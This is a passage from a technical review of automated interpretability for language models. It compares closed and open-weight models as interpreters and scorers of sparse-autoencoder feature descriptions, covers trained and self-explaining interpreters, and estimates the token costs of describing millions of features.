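The choice between closed and open models also arises for the scorer. Paulo and colleagues had three models score the same descriptions, with these medians:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Replacing Llama 70B with Claude as the scorer lowered the detection score by 0.02 and raised the simulation score by 0.04. Replacing Llama with Claude as the interpreter changed those scores by only 0.01. Comparing Claude's descriptions scored by Claude with Llama's descriptions scored by Llama would therefore mostly measure the difference between the scorers.

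One of the rows for the 8-billion-parameter Llama may be a copying error. Its fuzzing and detection medians, and the ranges around them, are the same here as in the comparison of interpreters, and a model is very unlikely to get identical results in two different jobs. The general pattern is probably right, because EleutherAI had already found that smaller scorers gave lower scores. It also found that scores from different scorers rose and fell together, and suggested that researchers could work out a conversion between them.

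Claude seems to be the better simulator. On 100 features, the correlation between simulation and fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75 when Claude was the simulator, and the correlation between simulation and detection scores rose from 0.31 to 0.38. A less accurate simulator adds errors, which would weaken both correlations. On the yes/no tests, which are easier, there is little sign that a closed scorer does better.

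Puri and colleagues tested scorers differently. They had GPT-4o rate how clearly each of about 288,000 texts expressed a concept from Neuronpedia's descriptions, then counted how often other models gave the same rating:

| Scorer | Not expressed | Partly expressed | Clearly expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (4-bit) | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
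| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |

GPT-4o mini was better at recognizing texts without the concept, while Llama 70B was better at recognizing clear examples of it. FADE excludes partial matches, and on the other two categories Llama's average agreement is 91%, compared with 86% for GPT-4o mini.

Counting all texts equally gives the opposite order. GPT-4o mini's ratings match GPT-4o's on about 88% of the texts, and Llama's match on about 84%. But GPT-4o rated 84.5% of the texts as not expressing the concept, so a scorer that always gave that answer would match GPT-4o slightly more often than Llama does, without ever identifying a text that expresses the concept.

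Llama's errors on unrelated text still matter because there is so much of it. Llama's ratings differed from GPT-4o's on 11.3% of the texts without the concept, or about 27,000, while GPT-4o rated fewer than 20,000 texts in total as clear examples. Even if Llama rated most of those 27,000 as partial matches, a few thousand false clear matches could noticeably change a purity score.

A model can agree with GPT-4o and still be inaccurate. GPT-4o mini comes from the same company and probably shares some of GPT-4o's tendencies, including its mistakes. If a Llama model had been the standard, the ranking might have favored other Llama models.

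### One model as interpreter and scorer

Many studies use the same model to write and score descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* argues that this should be safe because checking a description is usually easier than writing one, so a model can reliably judge its own work. The paper's second reason is that the model writes and scores in separate calls, with no memory carried over between them.

Plain favoritism is unlikely for another reason. The recorded activations decide whether the scorer's predictions were right, so liking the wording wouldn't help it.

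A model may still use a phrase loosely when it describes a feature and then read it in the same loose way when it scores. The description would work for that model but less well for a different model or a person. This may be one reason Claude Haiku 4.5, which did both jobs, got a much better score with its own description, "The phrase 'so far'", than with the researchers' fuller one.

To measure the effect, each model has to score both its own descriptions and the other's. Suppose models A and B describe the same features and get these scores:

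| | A scores | B scores |
|---|---|---|
| A writes | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| B writes | 0.73 | 0.75 |

A's descriptions average 0.77 and B's average 0.74, so A is the better interpreter by 0.03. Scores average 0.765 when a model scores its own descriptions and 0.745 when it scores the other model's, so self-scoring adds 0.02. The gap between A and B would be 0.05 if A were the only scorer and 0.01 if B were.

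Models may do slightly better with a scorer from their own family, which could explain part of the difference between the two main comparisons. Paulo and colleagues mostly used Llama as the scorer and found that Llama did about as well as Claude. Puri and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the scorer and found that GPT-4o did better than Llama. If there is such an effect, the first study understated the closed model's advantage and the second overstated it, and both results would fit a small advantage for closed models. But the studies also used different measures, and neither tested both kinds of interpreter with both kinds of scorer, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

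### Qwen and Mistral score each other

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a November 2026 study, avoids self-scoring by having Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B score only each other's descriptions. For each feature, the interpreter sees up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the activation range. The scorer then judges up to 50 activating and 50 inactive excerpts from different articles, and the AUC is the description's score.

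Each cell in the study's tables contains two numbers, such as 0.551/0.732. These are scores for two SAEs, with the same interpreter and scorer used for both. They are easy to misread as scores for the two interpreters.

The study mainly compares two kinds of SAE. In many models, a few enormous activation values make one direction account for most of the variance. A standard SAE uses some of its units to reconstruct that direction, and these units can look very important without having a clear meaning. The study therefore trains a second SAE after removing the direction. In Pythia-1.4B, a small subject model, the average score for the 100 most important features was 0.551 with the standard SAE and 0.732 with the second when Qwen wrote the descriptions and Mistral scored them. With the roles reversed, the scores were 0.669 and 0.743.

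Comparing the two arrangements requires looking across the tables. These are averages over the eight subject models, using only the standard SAEs:

| Features and inactive text | Qwen writes, Mistral scores | Mistral writes, Qwen scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, random text | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Random features, harder text | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Most important features, random text | 0.63 | 0.69 |
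| Most important features, harder text | 0.57 | 0.64 |

For randomly chosen features, the arrangement with Qwen as the interpreter scored higher on ordinary text in all eight subject models, but it had no advantage on the harder text, which consists of excerpts on which a similar feature is active. For the most important features, the other arrangement did better overall.

Even the consistent 0.03 advantage doesn't show that Qwen writes better descriptions, since Mistral may be the better scorer. The study only had each model score the other's descriptions. To separate how well a model writes descriptions from how well it scores them, the study would also need to have each model score its own.

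The design is more useful for checking whether a finding depends on one particular pair of models. The new SAE improved the scores of the most important features in GPT-2, all three Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B in both arrangements, but the size of the improvement was much less consistent. In GPT-2, it was 0.257 with Qwen as the interpreter and 0.049 with Mistral. A study with only one arrangement would still have found an improvement, but its estimate of the size could have been off by a factor of five.

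A similar experiment in which a closed model and an open-weight model each score their own descriptions and each other's would test this question much better than either of the main comparisons. It would also need a prompt tuned separately for each interpreter.

### Newer models

The newest model in the two quantitative comparisons of closed and open-weight interpreters is Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024. Stronger models have since replaced every model in both comparisons. Later research has used newer interpreters, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, but mostly to describe features rather than to compare models. The agent study that tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet included only closed models, and it measured how often a revision was better than the first draft.

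Researchers also still use older models as judges. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) used GPT-4o, by then more than two years old, to rate how consistent each feature's activating text was on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping the same judge makes new results easier to compare with old ones, but it also carries over whatever that model tends to miss.

Newer models probably wouldn't change detection scores much. In the results of Paulo and colleagues, Llama 70B, Claude and a human all had median detection scores of 0.74 or 0.75, which suggests that the features, the excerpts or the scorer limited the scores. Clarity scores have more room to improve, since even GPT-4o reached only 0.61. If newer closed models have an advantage over newer open ones, it is most likely to appear in a test that depends on the details of the description.

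Most large pipelines don't use the strongest closed models. Neuronpedia has relied on Flash-Lite, whose place in its maker's lineup is more like GPT-4o mini's than GPT-4o's. The nearest published comparison is between GPT-4o mini and the compressed Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o mini scored 0.04 higher on clarity and tied on responsiveness and purity, but it was also the evaluator.

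## What does access to the interpreter's weights make possible?

Those comparisons used the open-weight models as released, apart from some compression. Anyone with a model's weights can also retrain it to describe features, or give it a feature's direction as input instead of text. A trained interpreter can be much better than the original model, but it tends to be best at whatever its training rewarded.

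### Training on the best of many attempts

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so each neuron got two descriptions.

The method relies on the fact that an interpreter's answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next. For one neuron in the last layer, the best of five descriptions was about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and it scored 0.86 on simulation. The others scored between 0.01 and 0.28, and one of them was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The pipeline therefore has three steps:

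1. The interpreter writes many descriptions of a neuron. Each attempt uses a different selection of 10 to 20 strong examples and a different worked example.
2. A simulator predicts the neuron's activations from each description on 25 new excerpts, 20 of them strongly activating and five random. The software keeps the description with the highest correlation.
3. The winning descriptions become training data for a new interpreter, which learns to write on most attempts what the old one wrote only occasionally.

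The second step is to score almost 23 million descriptions, 25 for each direction of each neuron. Simulation with an ordinary prompted model was too slow for this because it requires a large model and a long prompt. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to output a number from 0 to 10 at every token, where it would normally predict the next word. The fine-tuned model needs only the description and the excerpt, with no instructions or worked examples.

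A simulator is best trained on accurate descriptions, but Choi and colleagues were building one in order to find them. They therefore trained two simulators. They trained the first on randomly chosen descriptions of about 2,100 neurons, used it to pick the best descriptions for another 2,000 neurons, and trained the second on those.

The average score of the best description rose quickly over the first few attempts and then more slowly. It followed a power law so closely that a curve fitted to the first 25 attempts predicted the results for 26 to 50. A power law with a ceiling has the form

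score = *c* − *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

where *k* is the number of attempts and *c* is the ceiling. With made-up values of *c* = 0.7, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, the score would be 0.40 after one attempt, 0.55 after four and 0.625 after 16. Each fourfold increase in attempts would halve the distance to the ceiling.

Training an interpreter reduces the number of attempts it needs to describe a neuron well. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuned it on the best ones. They didn't have the model's weights, so they had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The original GPT-4o mini needed 150 attempts to match the fine-tuned version's results with 50.

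Transluce then used the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to describe every neuron, and trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on the best of those descriptions, covering 8,000 neurons. Llama scored higher on simulation than the closed GPT-4o mini, even though the latter was also fine-tuned, but this second round of training helped much less than the first. Transluce still published the GPT-4o mini descriptions, because it could generate them faster through OpenAI's service than by running Llama on its own hardware.

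This result is the best evidence that a small open-weight interpreter can match a closed one after training, but it has two weaknesses. Llama learned from the closed model's descriptions, so the result doesn't show that an open-weight model could have matched the closed model without them. The simulator was also a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which may have favored an interpreter built from the same model.

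### Comparison with a human expert

Choi and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini with a person on 100 neurons. Four people tried the task, and the one who scored best wrote the descriptions and could see the simulator's scores while revising them. On new text, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The automated description was better for 75 of the 100 neurons.

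The model had 25 attempts per neuron, while the person made about three. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions from a similar interpreter. With an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, a smaller lead for the model. The comparison shows that the whole procedure of writing, scoring and selecting descriptions beats a careful person on this score, but not that the interpreter understands a neuron better than a person does.

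Choi and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator might learn patterns that people wouldn't recognize, and then reward descriptions that only it can use. The test was also limited because most of its excerpts came from the neurons' strongest activations.

Puri and colleagues object to fine-tuning on the descriptions with the best simulation scores. They think this improved clarity, which is similar to simulation, but neglected responsiveness and purity. They found that the descriptions they wrote for a sample of the same neurons had slightly lower clarity than Transluce's but much higher responsiveness and purity.

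Low purity could also mean that the neurons have several unrelated meanings, but that can't be the whole explanation, because different descriptions of the same neurons had higher purity. Puri and colleagues probably had an advantage here, as in their comparison with Neuronpedia, because they had tuned their prompt on these measures. The objection also isn't specific to open-weight models, since a fine-tuned closed model wrote the descriptions in Transluce's database.

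### Putting the feature into the prompt

All of these interpreters read text that activates a feature. An interpreter can also work from the feature's direction in the SAE's decoder. Researchers insert this direction into the interpreter's own activations, at the position of a placeholder in a prompt that asks what the placeholder means. Closed services don't accept activations as input, so outsiders can do this only with an open-weight interpreter.

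Without training, the results are unreliable. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature in Llama 3.3 70B that responds to event-handling code, such as code that responds to a click on a button. When they inserted the feature's direction at one strength, the model described "a small hill or mound of earth". At twice the strength, it described a device that detects and reports events, and at three times the strength, a formal meeting. All three answers are fluent, so a reader who saw only one would have little reason to doubt it.

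Meng and colleagues trained the interpreter to make this more reliable. Their method, SAEVerbalizer, starts with existing descriptions from Neuronpedia. A language model filters these, keeping features whose examples share a clear pattern and whose descriptions are specific and fit the examples. For each remaining feature, the software inserts the direction *v* at one layer of a Gemma 3 model, changing the activations *h* at several positions in the prompt to

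*h*′ = *h* + α × *n* × *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *n* is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α sets the strength. The default of α = 0.2 makes the inserted direction a fifth as long as the activations around it. Training changes only the layers after the insertion. After training, results were about the same for any α from 0.1 to 1, and much worse only at 0.01.

Meng and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma on features that it hadn't trained on. A language model judged whether each new description agreed with the one on Neuronpedia:

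| Training descriptions | Agreement, standard test set | Agreement, stricter test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% |

The stricter test set contains only features whose Neuronpedia descriptions met a higher quality standard. The first 1,500 training descriptions account for most of the improvement. Without further training, the interpreter also reached 64.4% agreement on the standard test set for a smaller SAE trained on the same layer.

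The scores are modest, given that the test includes only features that already have good descriptions, and they fall sharply with smaller models. With 12,000 training descriptions, the best result on the standard set was 32.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and 19.6% for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues note that agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't prove a description correct, and that they trained each version only once.

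Some of the disagreements favor the new interpreter. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer described it as "forever", the word that activates the feature most in its top examples. When Meng and colleagues inserted the directions of two features together, one about love and enthusiasm and the other about coffee, the interpreter produced "love of coffee". These are selected examples, but they suggest that the interpreter uses some information from the direction and isn't just producing plausible descriptions.

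### Does a model explain itself best?

An interpreter that reads directions may have an advantage when the directions come from its own activations. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* by training several models to describe SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B. They again used training data from Neuronpedia, but inserted the direction at the start of the model, in place of a word.

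Llama 3.1 70B uses longer lists of activations than the 8B model, so Li and colleagues needed a projection, a matrix that converts directions from one model's format to the other's. They tried starting it from random numbers and from a matrix that already matched the two models' activations on ordinary text.

The first column of the table is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how similar each description is to Neuronpedia's. The other columns are simulation scores, first for SAE features and then for complete activations, which the interpreters had not trained on.

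| Interpreter | Similarity | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, complete activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject model) | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, matched projection | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
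| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

On complete activations, the small model describes itself much better than the much stronger 70B model describes it. On SAE features, the 70B model with the matched projection scores within 0.02 of the small model on both measures, and the difference in simulation score isn't significant.

The older Llama 3 8B does about as well as the subject model itself, so an interpreter doesn't need to be the same model as the subject, though it seems to need similar activations. The two versions of the 70B model support this, since the one whose projection started out matched to the subject's activations did far better.

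Qwen did worse than Llama here, but not because it is a worse interpreter in general. When Qwen3 8B was the subject, it was better than Llama at predicting how changes to its own activations would affect its output, getting the whole answer right 64% of the time compared with Llama's 54%.

A model that explains its own features also learns from less data. When trained on 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the full training set), Llama reached 71% of its final similarity score, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score.

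Self-explanation isn't always better than explanation by a stronger model. Meng and colleagues used a projection so that their 27-billion-parameter interpreter could describe features from the smaller Gemma models. On the 1-billion-parameter model's features, the interpreter did slightly better than the small model trained to explain itself, with 18.2% agreement against 17.6% on the standard set and 39.0% against 35.5% on the set of low-numbered features. For the 4-billion-parameter model, self-explanation did better, with 37.6% agreement against 32.8%. The advantage of interpreting its own activations may not be enough to make up for a very small model's weaker writing.

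Both experiments compare models that read directions, so they don't show that a small model would beat Claude or GPT at reading excerpts. The closest comparison is with Neuronpedia's existing descriptions, which come from an interpreter that read excerpts. In the study by Li and colleagues, those descriptions had a simulation score of 0.43, slightly below the 0.45 or 0.46 for Llama's descriptions of itself.

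### Do trained interpreters copy their teachers' mistakes?

A model trained on Neuronpedia's descriptions can outscore them. Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy measurements, where the line can be closer to the truth than most of the points. Suppose ten similar features respond to code for handling events, and three have descriptions that are wrong in different ways. The interpreter has no consistent error to learn, so it will probably describe all ten in terms of event handling. But if all ten descriptions are just "code", the interpreter will learn to describe the features that way too.

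Training should therefore remove random mistakes and keep systematic ones, and the evidence mostly fits this. Li and colleagues read 100 cases in which their interpreter got the lowest similarity rating. They blamed the existing description in 43.5% of the cases and errors by the interpreter in about 27%. The rest involved features that were almost never active or mistakes by the rating model. One feature responds to phrases such as "rather than", but its Neuronpedia description was about computational processes. The trained interpreter correctly described it as responding to comparisons and contrasts.

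Pepper and colleagues reduced the room for copying by leaving the language model unchanged. They trained only a small adapter that adjusts the direction before it goes in:

*f*(*h*) = α*h* + *b*

The adapter learns one number α and one list *b*, or 4,097 numbers in all for Llama 3.1 8B, far too few to memorize thousands of descriptions. An adapter with 16.8 million numbers fitted its training descriptions far more closely but did no better on new descriptions than several much smaller adapters.

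In a generation test on Llama 3.3 70B, 69.7% of the texts written from the best adapter's descriptions activated the feature, compared with 50.0% for the descriptions it was trained on. An extra term made this adapter many times larger than the one above. The adapter had six attempts per feature, so the fairer comparison is with the original description plus five paraphrases, which reached 60.4%. The adapter also scored higher on detection, but on one SAE for the 8B model, the best adapter only tied with the original descriptions on that test. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the model and the test.

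The list *b* accounted for about 85% of the adapter's improvement during training, and it seems to store what descriptions usually look like. When Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on descriptions in capital letters, the adapter produced capitalized descriptions too. Vague wording in the training descriptions could carry over in the same way.

One remedy is to train the interpreter on the feature's activations as well as on existing descriptions. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first trained an interpreter to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions. The interpreter then wrote several descriptions of each new feature, and another model wrote text from each description. The researchers ran this text through the subject model to measure how strongly it activated the feature. They then trained the interpreter to prefer the description whose text activated the feature most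 over one that sounded plausible but whose text activated it clearly less, and repeated the process for a second round.

Of the three stages, imitation alone produced the worst interpreter. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of activation feedback raised by 26 percentage points the share of texts written from the descriptions that activated the feature. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the description changed from "HTML tags and their attributes" to the specific tags for superscript text, and the share of texts that activated the feature rose from 0% with the first description to 100% with the final one.

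He and colleagues also compared their interpreter with closed models newer than those in the earlier comparisons. The table gives the percentage of written texts that activated the feature, for two layers of each subject model. The interpreter was always the chat version of the subject model.

| Subject model and layer | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
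| Gemma 2 9B, first | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, first | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

The trained open-weight model scores highest in every comparison, by 3 to 9 points, but its training rewarded almost exactly what this test measures, and Claude and GPT-5 had no such training. Puri and colleagues found the same problem with Transluce's interpreter. The training reward also depends on the single highest activation, so it favors descriptions that list strong triggers, even if they omit much of what else activates the feature. For example, one description names the Dart programming language, two of its code libraries and several programming terms. Text that combined these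 activated the feature far above the highest value on Neuronpedia, but that result is weak evidence about the feature's ordinary activations.

SAEExplainer also did better on a measure that wasn't part of its training. He and colleagues checked how often unrelated features got similar descriptions, which is a sign of vagueness. The rate was 3.7% for SAEExplainer, 6.7% for Claude and 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions. The improvement therefore probably isn't limited to the measure SAEExplainer was trained on.

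### Access to probabilities

Access to the weights also helps with scoring. Simulation is fastest when the scorer processes a whole excerpt in one pass. The prompt contains the description and the excerpt, with a placeholder after each token where its activation would go. The software then looks up the scorer's probability for each number from 0 to 10 at every placeholder. If the probabilities are 0.6 for 0, 0.3 for 5 and 0.1 for 10, the predicted activation is 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.5.

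Simulating a feature's activations on every token in one step requires the interpreter's probabilities at positions inside the prompt, usually given as log-probabilities. Surprisal scoring needs them too. Choi and colleagues noted in 2024 that this requirement ruled out most closed models as simulators. A closed model can still write out a number for every token, but that takes many steps instead of one.

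Closed services don't seem to have become more open since then. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists only two supported model services that can provide log-probabilities for the prompt. One is vLLM, a program for running open-weight models, and the other is an Amazon service that has to run vLLM itself. Some closed models provide log-probabilities for the text they write, but those aren't enough for this kind of simulation. In the developer forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, for example, a user reported getting them from these two models with reasoning switched off. In August 2025, EleutherAI (2025) made the one-pass method the default in its Delphi pipeline for models that users run themselves.

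### Training services, reruns and private text

Transluce could fine-tune GPT-4o mini because OpenAI sold that service, which it is now closing. Since May 2026, OpenAI has refused fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one, and active customers can start jobs only until January 6, 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The software company Tessl reports that businesses can still fine-tune Gemini through Google and Claude through Amazon. These services could support Transluce's approach, which trains on text, but not an approach that inserts directions into the interpreter.

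Retiring a closed model also makes it harder to repeat studies that used it. OpenAI plans to shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, less than a year and a half after its release. After that, nobody outside the company will be able to check what the model would have written with a different prompt or a different sample of excerpts. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as somebody keeps the file. Transluce has published the weights of the simulator from the self-explanation study, so other groups can use it to score new descriptions.

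Using an open-weight model doesn't guarantee that others can rerun a study exactly, because researchers may not release the version they trained. Meng and colleagues couldn't compare SAEVerbalizer directly with SAEExplainer, partly because they found no public copy of SAEExplainer's trained weights or data. An exact rerun also requires the original prompts, excerpts and settings.

Open-weight interpreters have a clearer advantage with confidential text. If a hospital studied features on its patients' records, the prompts would contain excerpts from those records, and the provider of a closed interpreter would receive them. Some closed services let customers choose a region for their data. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI offered a fast version of GPT-6.1 Sol with data residency in the United States or the European Union. The text still goes to another company, while an open-weight model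 can run on the hospital's own machines. An interpreter that reads feature directions doesn't need the excerpts, although somebody still has to check its descriptions against real text.

These restrictions apply to outsiders. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons in 2023, it had the weights of both models. A company with this access can fine-tune its interpreter, read any probability, keep old versions and process private text internally. It can also train a closed model to describe that model's own features. Pepper and colleagues point out that the leading labs already have millions of labeled features for this training.

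## What does it cost to describe a million features?

Researchers who use an interpreter through a service pay by the token. The service usually charges one price for input, the text it receives, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. The cost of describing *N* features is

cost = *N* × (*T*₍in₎ × *P*₍in₎ + *T*₍out₎ × *P*₍out₎)

where *T* is the number of tokens per feature and *P* the price per token. In July 2024, EleutherAI measured an average of 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so a million descriptions would have cost 963 × $3 + 30 × $15, or about $3,340. EleutherAI reported $3,400. Input accounts for 87% of the total, so the length of the prompt matters much more than the length of the description.

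### Price and openness

EleutherAI put the cost of GPT-4o mini at only $160 per million descriptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is also closed, cost about 20 times as much. Prices can differ almost as much between models from the same company. *Semantic Regexes* estimates that describing all the features in a set of GPT-2 SAEs would cost $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. In tests by Puri and colleagues, GPT-4o scored only 0.03 higher than GPT-4o mini on clarity.

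EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, and $8,500 with Claude, a closed one. At EleutherAI's rates for GPT-4o mini, which is also closed, the same job would cost about $430, or a third as much as with Llama.

The prompt format also affects the cost. *Semantic Regexes* estimates that OpenAI's older prompt, which puts a number after every token, costs $68 with five examples per feature, while the marked-text prompt costs $54 with 20.

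### Scoring usually costs more than writing

A description takes one request, but a reliable score takes many. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing each description on 100 excerpts. Scaled up to a million features, their figures are:

| Scoring method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $5,880 | $55,000 |
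| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $6,760 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $187,000 | $2,191,000 |

Nobody outside Anthropic could have run simulation with Claude for $315,000, because the all-at-once method needs probabilities that closed services don't provide. They would have had to use the method in the last row of the table, at $2.2 million. Embedding scores cost far less, about $500 per million features, because they need only 4,000 tokens per feature and a very small model.

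Paulo and colleagues also state that writing a million descriptions would cost $200, which looks too low for their setup. For each feature, they show the interpreter 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, or 1,280 tokens in total. The Llama column in the table implies a price of about $0.34 per million tokens, so the excerpts alone would cost $435. Adding the 397 tokens of instructions that EleutherAI measured and a 30-token answer brings the total to about $580. Even with GPT-4o mini, the total would have been about $270. The $200 figure may come from an earlier version with shorter prompts, or include a discount that the paper doesn't mention.

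The error is small compared with the cost of scoring. Scoring a million features with both detection and fuzzing on Llama costs $12,640, more than 20 times the corrected cost of writing the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues used 200 excerpts per feature in their experiments, which would double the scoring cost.

In actual spending, too, scoring cost more than describing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to describe 540 features for about $5 and scored them for about $45. EleutherAI's $8,500 estimate looks more evenly split between the two, but its price for scoring covers only five excerpts per feature. EleutherAI ran detection with 70 excerpts per feature. At the same rate, scoring a million features with Claude would cost about $35,600 instead of $2,540.

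### What Transluce got for 4.6 cents

Choi and colleagues at Transluce report a cost of $0.046 per neuron, or $46,000 per million neurons. That is more than ten times EleutherAI's cost using Claude, even though Transluce's interpreter was a version of GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper model.

The difference is the number of attempts. The $0.046 pays for 50 descriptions and 50 simulation scores, from 25 attempts at each of a neuron's two directions. Writing the descriptions used 50.8 billion input tokens and 595 million output tokens and cost $15,951. That matches rates of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, twice the ordinary price of GPT-4o mini, presumably because OpenAI charged more for the fine-tuned version.

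Scoring took 2,891 hours of processor time and cost $5,174, or about $226 per million descriptions, each tested on 25 excerpts. At the rates in the table, all-at-once simulation with Llama 70B would cost $9,000 per million descriptions for the same number of excerpts each. Training a small simulator made scoring about 40 times cheaper. The $0.046 doesn't include the cost of training the models or collecting the examples.

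For comparison, the human expert in the same study took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At $30 an hour, that would be $1.80.

### Prices in late 2026

The same formula works with current prices. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists one of the strongest closed models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, its cheap closed model. *Inference Pricing*, a December 1 price list from the cloud company DigitalOcean, gives $0.10 and $0.70 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists two prices for the company's open-weight models, the lower one for use outside peak hours.

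The table uses EleutherAI's token counts for the short prompt. For the long prompt, it uses the 4,000 input and 200 output tokens that *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports for 40 examples and a fuller answer.

| Interpreter | Weights | A million features, short prompt | A million features, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8,900 | $40,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | $111 | $500 |
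| gpt-oss-120b | Open | $117 | $540 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | Open | $232 | $1,012 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | Open | $695 | $3,036 |

Fable costs 80 times as much as Luna, the other closed model. Luna costs almost the same as OpenAI's open-weight model. Describing the 30 million features in Gemma Scope with the short prompt would cost about $3,300 with Luna and $267,000 with Fable.

Openness does affect price in another way, because any company can host an open-weight model, and prices for the same weights can differ about ninefold. For the July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a million descriptions with the short prompt cost $463 from DeepSeek at peak hours and $143 from DigitalOcean. Doubleword, which specializes in batch work, would charge $51 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours.

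These estimates assume that the model answers immediately. Many current models reason first, and services generally bill the reasoning as output. A thousand tokens of reasoning per feature would add $40,000 to the bill for Fable and $500 to the bill for Luna. With the short prompt, both bills would be five and a half times the original estimates.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* reports that GPT-5.2 costs $0.0235 per feature, but the paper's token counts come to only $0.0098 at the listed price of $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. Reasoning tokens may explain the difference. It would take about 980 of them per feature, though the paper doesn't mention any. Before a large run, it is safer to describe a few hundred features and check the bill.

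### Using a service or running the model yourself

An open-weight model can also run on processors that the researcher owns or rents by the hour. Whether this saves money depends on how fast they work. The break-even speed is

descriptions per hour = hourly price of the processor / service's price per description

DigitalOcean rents out an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, for $4.41 an hour. In March 2026 it charged $0.65 per million tokens for its hosted Llama 3.3 70B, or $0.000645 for a short description. A rented H100 therefore has to produce about 6,800 descriptions an hour, or 1.9 a second, to match that price.

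That seems achievable. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so Llama needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. If the software processes the shared instructions only once, each description requires processing about 600 new tokens. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second could then write four descriptions a second. A million descriptions would take 70 hours and cost about $310, compared with $645 through the service.

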